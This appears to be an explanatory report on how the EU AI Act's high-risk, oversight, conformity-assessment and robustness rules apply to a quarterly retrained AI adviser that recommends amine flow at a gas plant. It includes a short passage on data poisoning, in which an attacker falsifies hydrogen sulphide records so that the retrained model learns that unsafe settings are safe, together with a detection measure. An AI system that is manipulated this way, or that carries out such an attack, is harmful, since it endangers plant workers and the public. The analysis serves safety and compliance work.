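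The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) show how regulators are likely to decide, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists three conditions for a system to be high-risk in the critical infrastructure category. The system must be a safety component, it must help manage or operate one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and the deployer must be a "critical entity" designated under another EU law. The same adviser could therefore be high-risk at one gas plant but not at an identical plant whose operator lacks the designation. The formaldehyde plant would fall outside this category because chemical production is not on the list.

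According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft also counts a system as a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Three versions of the adviser would probably fare differently:

| What the adviser does | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends settings that save steam | Not high-risk | It only optimises, and the interlock works independently |
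| Warns that hydrogen sulphide will soon exceed the limit | Unclear | The draft's examples point both ways |
| Adjusts the limit at which the interlock trips | High-risk | It controls another system that performs a safety function |

A European Commission draft gives the example of a system that warns a grid control centre of coming outages. The draft classifies it as not high-risk because it is one precaution among several and a wrong prediction would not cause an outage. But this reasoning covers only false alarms. Operators who rely on the warnings may check less themselves, so a missed warning can contribute to an outage. By contrast, a system that looks for anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk, according to McCann FitzGerald's summary.

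The draft is also inconsistent about whether a system counts as a safety component if the infrastructure can run without it, so a vendor could find an example to support either answer. The draft includes a detector for heavy vehicles on a weak bridge, although people could manage the bridge without it, but excludes a predictive maintenance tool partly because the infrastructure can run without it.

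Systems used solely for cybersecurity are also outside the critical infrastructure category. The European Commission gives the example of a system that monitors a grid's communication networks and operates independently of the equipment that controls the grid. Le and Stadler's agent does not fit that description because it restarts water tanks in response to an attack, so the exclusion may not cover it.

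### Start dates and older systems

The requirements for critical infrastructure apply from December 2, 2027, and those for safety components of regulated products apply from August 2, 2028. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An advisory system for critical infrastructure that is first used in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from requirements that would apply if it were first used in January 2028.

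The European Parliament and Council do not specify whether retraining is a significant change of design. If changing only the network weights doesn't count, the adviser could be retrained every quarter for ten years without an assessment, even though the fortieth version might behave nothing like the first.

The exemption also covers further units of the same "type and model". This makes sense for mass-produced devices, where testing one unit is good evidence about the next. But an adviser trained for a second plant would contain a different policy, even if the vendor sold it under the same name.

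### What "a human decides" requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it in any situation, and stop it in a safe state, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Vendors often respond to safety concerns by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, but that alone does not meet this requirement.

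The authority to refuse is the clearest of these requirements. The Act also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But formal authority may not be enough. If a supervisor demands a written explanation when operators refuse but not when they accept, they have a reason to accept. The Yokkaichi operators who phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the policy seem to have been unsure of their authority.

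An operator who sees only "reduce amine flow by 6 percent" has too little information to judge the recommendation. They would also need the predicted hydrogen sulphide level, the remaining safety margin and an indication of whether current conditions resemble those in the training data.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but it sets no minimum time for the decision. Suppose that after the operator accepts a bad recommendation, hydrogen sulphide reaches the limit in 12 minutes. The analyser takes 4 minutes to show the rise, the operator takes 3 to notice it and 4 to find the cause, and the restored amine flow takes 5 to work. These steps take 16 minutes in total, so the interlock trips even though the operator made no mistake after accepting the advice. If engineers capped each recommended change at 2 percent instead of 6 and the level then rose a third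 as fast, the operator would have 36 minutes.

Stopping the adviser may also be unsafe, because the plant stays on the last accepted settings, perhaps with a margin that the adviser has already reduced. A stop procedure should therefore restore a conservative amine flow.

The weakest requirement is that the provider enable people to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not help much, since the intensive-care doctors knew that nobody had tested their system on current patients and still failed to stop about one unsafe dose in six. The European Parliament and Council also softened a general duty to train staff, so companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

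### When a retrained policy counts as new

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess whether it meets the requirements. For critical infrastructure, the European Commission's *Article 43* lets providers do this without an outside body. They must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not require a new assessment.

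Whether this exception covers the gas plant's adviser is debatable. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes systems that continue to learn as those that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions. The adviser adapts only when engineers retrain it and release a new version. This could count as slow learning or as a series of ordinary software updates.

If the vendor's retrained policies are ordinary updates, then under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, each one that may affect the system's compliance needs a new assessment. Retraining can change accuracy and robustness, which are both part of compliance. On this reading, the vendor could easily need four assessments a year.

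A change plan would be useful under either interpretation. It could allow new network weights but fix the reward, the sensors, the permitted range of recommendations and the tests each version has to pass. The limits would have to apply to individual recommendations as well as to the average, because the average can look acceptable even when a few recommendations are dangerous.

A plant that retrains the system itself takes over the provider's duties if the retraining counts as a substantial modification. The original vendor must then supply documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

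The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy. This is straightforward for a program that reads labels, but harder for one that recommends amine flow, because nobody knows the best flow for each hour in the plant's records. Scoring the system by its agreement with operators' past choices would count every improvement as an error, and the amount of steam saved doesn't measure safety. A more useful figure would be the share of simulated upsets in which following the advice leads to an interlock trip.

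*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance. Under this interpretation, the adviser would have to cope with disruptions such as a stuck gas analyser or a sudden change in the feed, as well as perform well on ordinary days.

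### Records that the adviser has influenced

Another problem with retraining is that the adviser influences the records it later learns from. Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk of such feedback loops. Quarterly retraining creates this loop even if it does not count as continued learning, in which case this specific duty may not apply.

Suppose operators used a high amine flow 20 percent of the time before the adviser was installed, or about 438 hours in a quarter. The adviser recommends a lower flow in all those hours, and operators accept nine times out of ten. The next quarter's records contain only about 44 hours of high flow.

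These 44 hours are not a random sample, because operators are most likely to refuse when they see signs of trouble. As a result, high amine flow now appears in the records mainly alongside high hydrogen sulphide. The same confounding can make vasopressors look deadly in hospital records. The retrained adviser could learn to avoid high flow when the plant needs it.

Keeping the older records in the training data and recording why operators refused would help. Engineers could also run the plant at a high flow for short periods under normal conditions, which loses some steam but gives a fairer comparison.

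An attacker could exploit retraining too. Article 15 calls for measures against data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training data. Even without access to the plant's controls, an attacker could lower the recorded hydrogen sulphide readings for hours when the amine flow was low. That could be enough to teach the next quarterly version that a low flow is safe. Engineers could guard against this by comparing the training data with a separate record from the interlock's analyser.

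### Machinery, interlocks and aircraft

Different rules apply if a manufacturer builds the policy into a machine, for example into the system that protects a gas compressor. The European Parliament and Council have removed machinery from the direct scope of most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. The French occupational safety body EUROGIP says manufacturers should then, in principle, not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

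The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The term clearly covers a policy that learns while the compressor runs, but it is less clear whether it covers one that engineers retrain elsewhere and then freeze. Pressure equipment is another product category to check, because the law firm Alston & Bird lists it among the products whose safety components can fall under the AI Act.

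Functional safety standards matter even if the adviser is not high-risk. IEC 61511 applies the principles of IEC 61508 to process plants. Both standards concern the interlock more than the adviser, and they require engineers to analyse how a change could affect safety before making it. Retraining the adviser can affect how often the interlock trips, even though the interlock's software stays the same. A new version whose advice keeps the plant closer to the limit may cause more trips, so engineers should review the plant's hazard analysis when they retrain the adviser.

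Giving the adviser its own safety function would be much harder to justify. Demonstrating even the lowest integrity level by testing alone takes 300,000 failure-free hours. Each quarterly version runs for about 2,190 hours, less than 1 percent of that, before the next one replaces it.

The AI Act applies to aviation indirectly, as it does to machinery. It requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when writing aviation rules for AI safety components. In the United States, the FAA distinguishes between AI that is frozen after training and AI that keeps learning. A policy retrained every quarter seems to belong in the first group because it is frozen while in use. But each retraining produces a different system, so the approval of one version is limited evidence about the next.

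### Whether the rules block useful systems

Companies object that such rules cost too much and cover too many harmless systems. The European Parliament and Council largely agreed, concluding that late technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected and that the old definition of a safety component risked covering more systems than the danger justified.

Another objection, on safety grounds, is that slow approval keeps outdated policies in use. If each assessment takes six weeks, a version trained on data up to the end of March goes into use in mid-May and is replaced in mid-August. By then its newest data are 19 weeks old, compared with 13 weeks if approval were immediate. If deposits build up quickly in the plant, the delay could do more harm than a less thorough assessment would.

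Lawmakers and regulators can reply that the rules now give providers plenty of flexibility. Optimisation tools are mostly exempt, providers of critical infrastructure systems assess their own systems, and planned changes to a learning system need no new assessment. Providers may also test high-risk systems under real conditions before putting them on the market, subject to safeguards. The law firm William Fry notes that the Commission resisted pressure to interpret "high-risk" broadly.

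For the gas plant, this reply is fairly convincing. If the adviser only saves steam, it may fall outside the high-risk rules, and if the rules do apply, its vendor can plan for retraining in advance. The lawmakers' claim that their changes do not reduce protection is harder to accept. The original requirements would have applied from August 2026, so plants have lost at least 16 months of protection. The exemption for optimisation tools also does not account for the fact that an adviser can save amine by using up the safety margin without performing a safety function.

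### Evidence for the first version and the fortieth

The plant would want much of the same evidence even if the adviser were not high-risk. For Article 15, Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, suggests documenting accuracy, error rates and limits, and testing the system under difficult or imperfect conditions. For this adviser, the file might contain the following:

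| Evidence | First approval | After each retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Purpose, permitted settings and conditions in which the adviser must stay silent | Confirmation that these are unchanged, or a full new approval |
| Simulated upsets | 300 upsets, including failed sensors and sudden changes in the feed | The same 300, plus new ones that the developers have not seen |
| Comparison | Differences from operators' past settings, with reasons | Every situation in which the advice differs noticeably from the previous version's |
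| Trial on live data, with the advice hidden from operators | Three months | Two weeks |
| Operators | A timed test that includes deliberately wrong advice | A briefing on what has changed, and a new test if the changes are large |
| Interlock | The number of trips assumed in the hazard analysis | Actual trips and near-trips for each version |
| Fallback | A rehearsed return to manual settings | The previous version, ready to reinstall |

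The new upsets are necessary because developers who see the same 300 every quarter will gradually adjust the adviser to them, even unintentionally. If a version handles all 300 safely, its failure rate in upsets of that kind is below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The two-week trial is much less informative, because two weeks without a serious error rule out only error rates above about one in 112 hours. The trial can show that the new version works with the plant's real sensors, but not that it is safe in an emergency.

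Even good tests let some dangerous versions through if there are enough versions. Suppose one retraining in ten produces a dangerous policy and the tests catch 95 percent of these. The chance that any given version is dangerous and passes is then 0.5 percent. Over 40 versions, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18 percent. If engineers halved the number of versions by retraining the adviser only when its performance had clearly declined, the chance would fall to about 10 percent.

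The plant would also have to count its own near misses. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes as events such as deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An interlock trip that prevents such harm would normally not qualify, even if the new version of the adviser caused the trip. The plant should therefore set its own limit in advance, such as returning to the previous version after a single trip that followed the adviser's recommendation.
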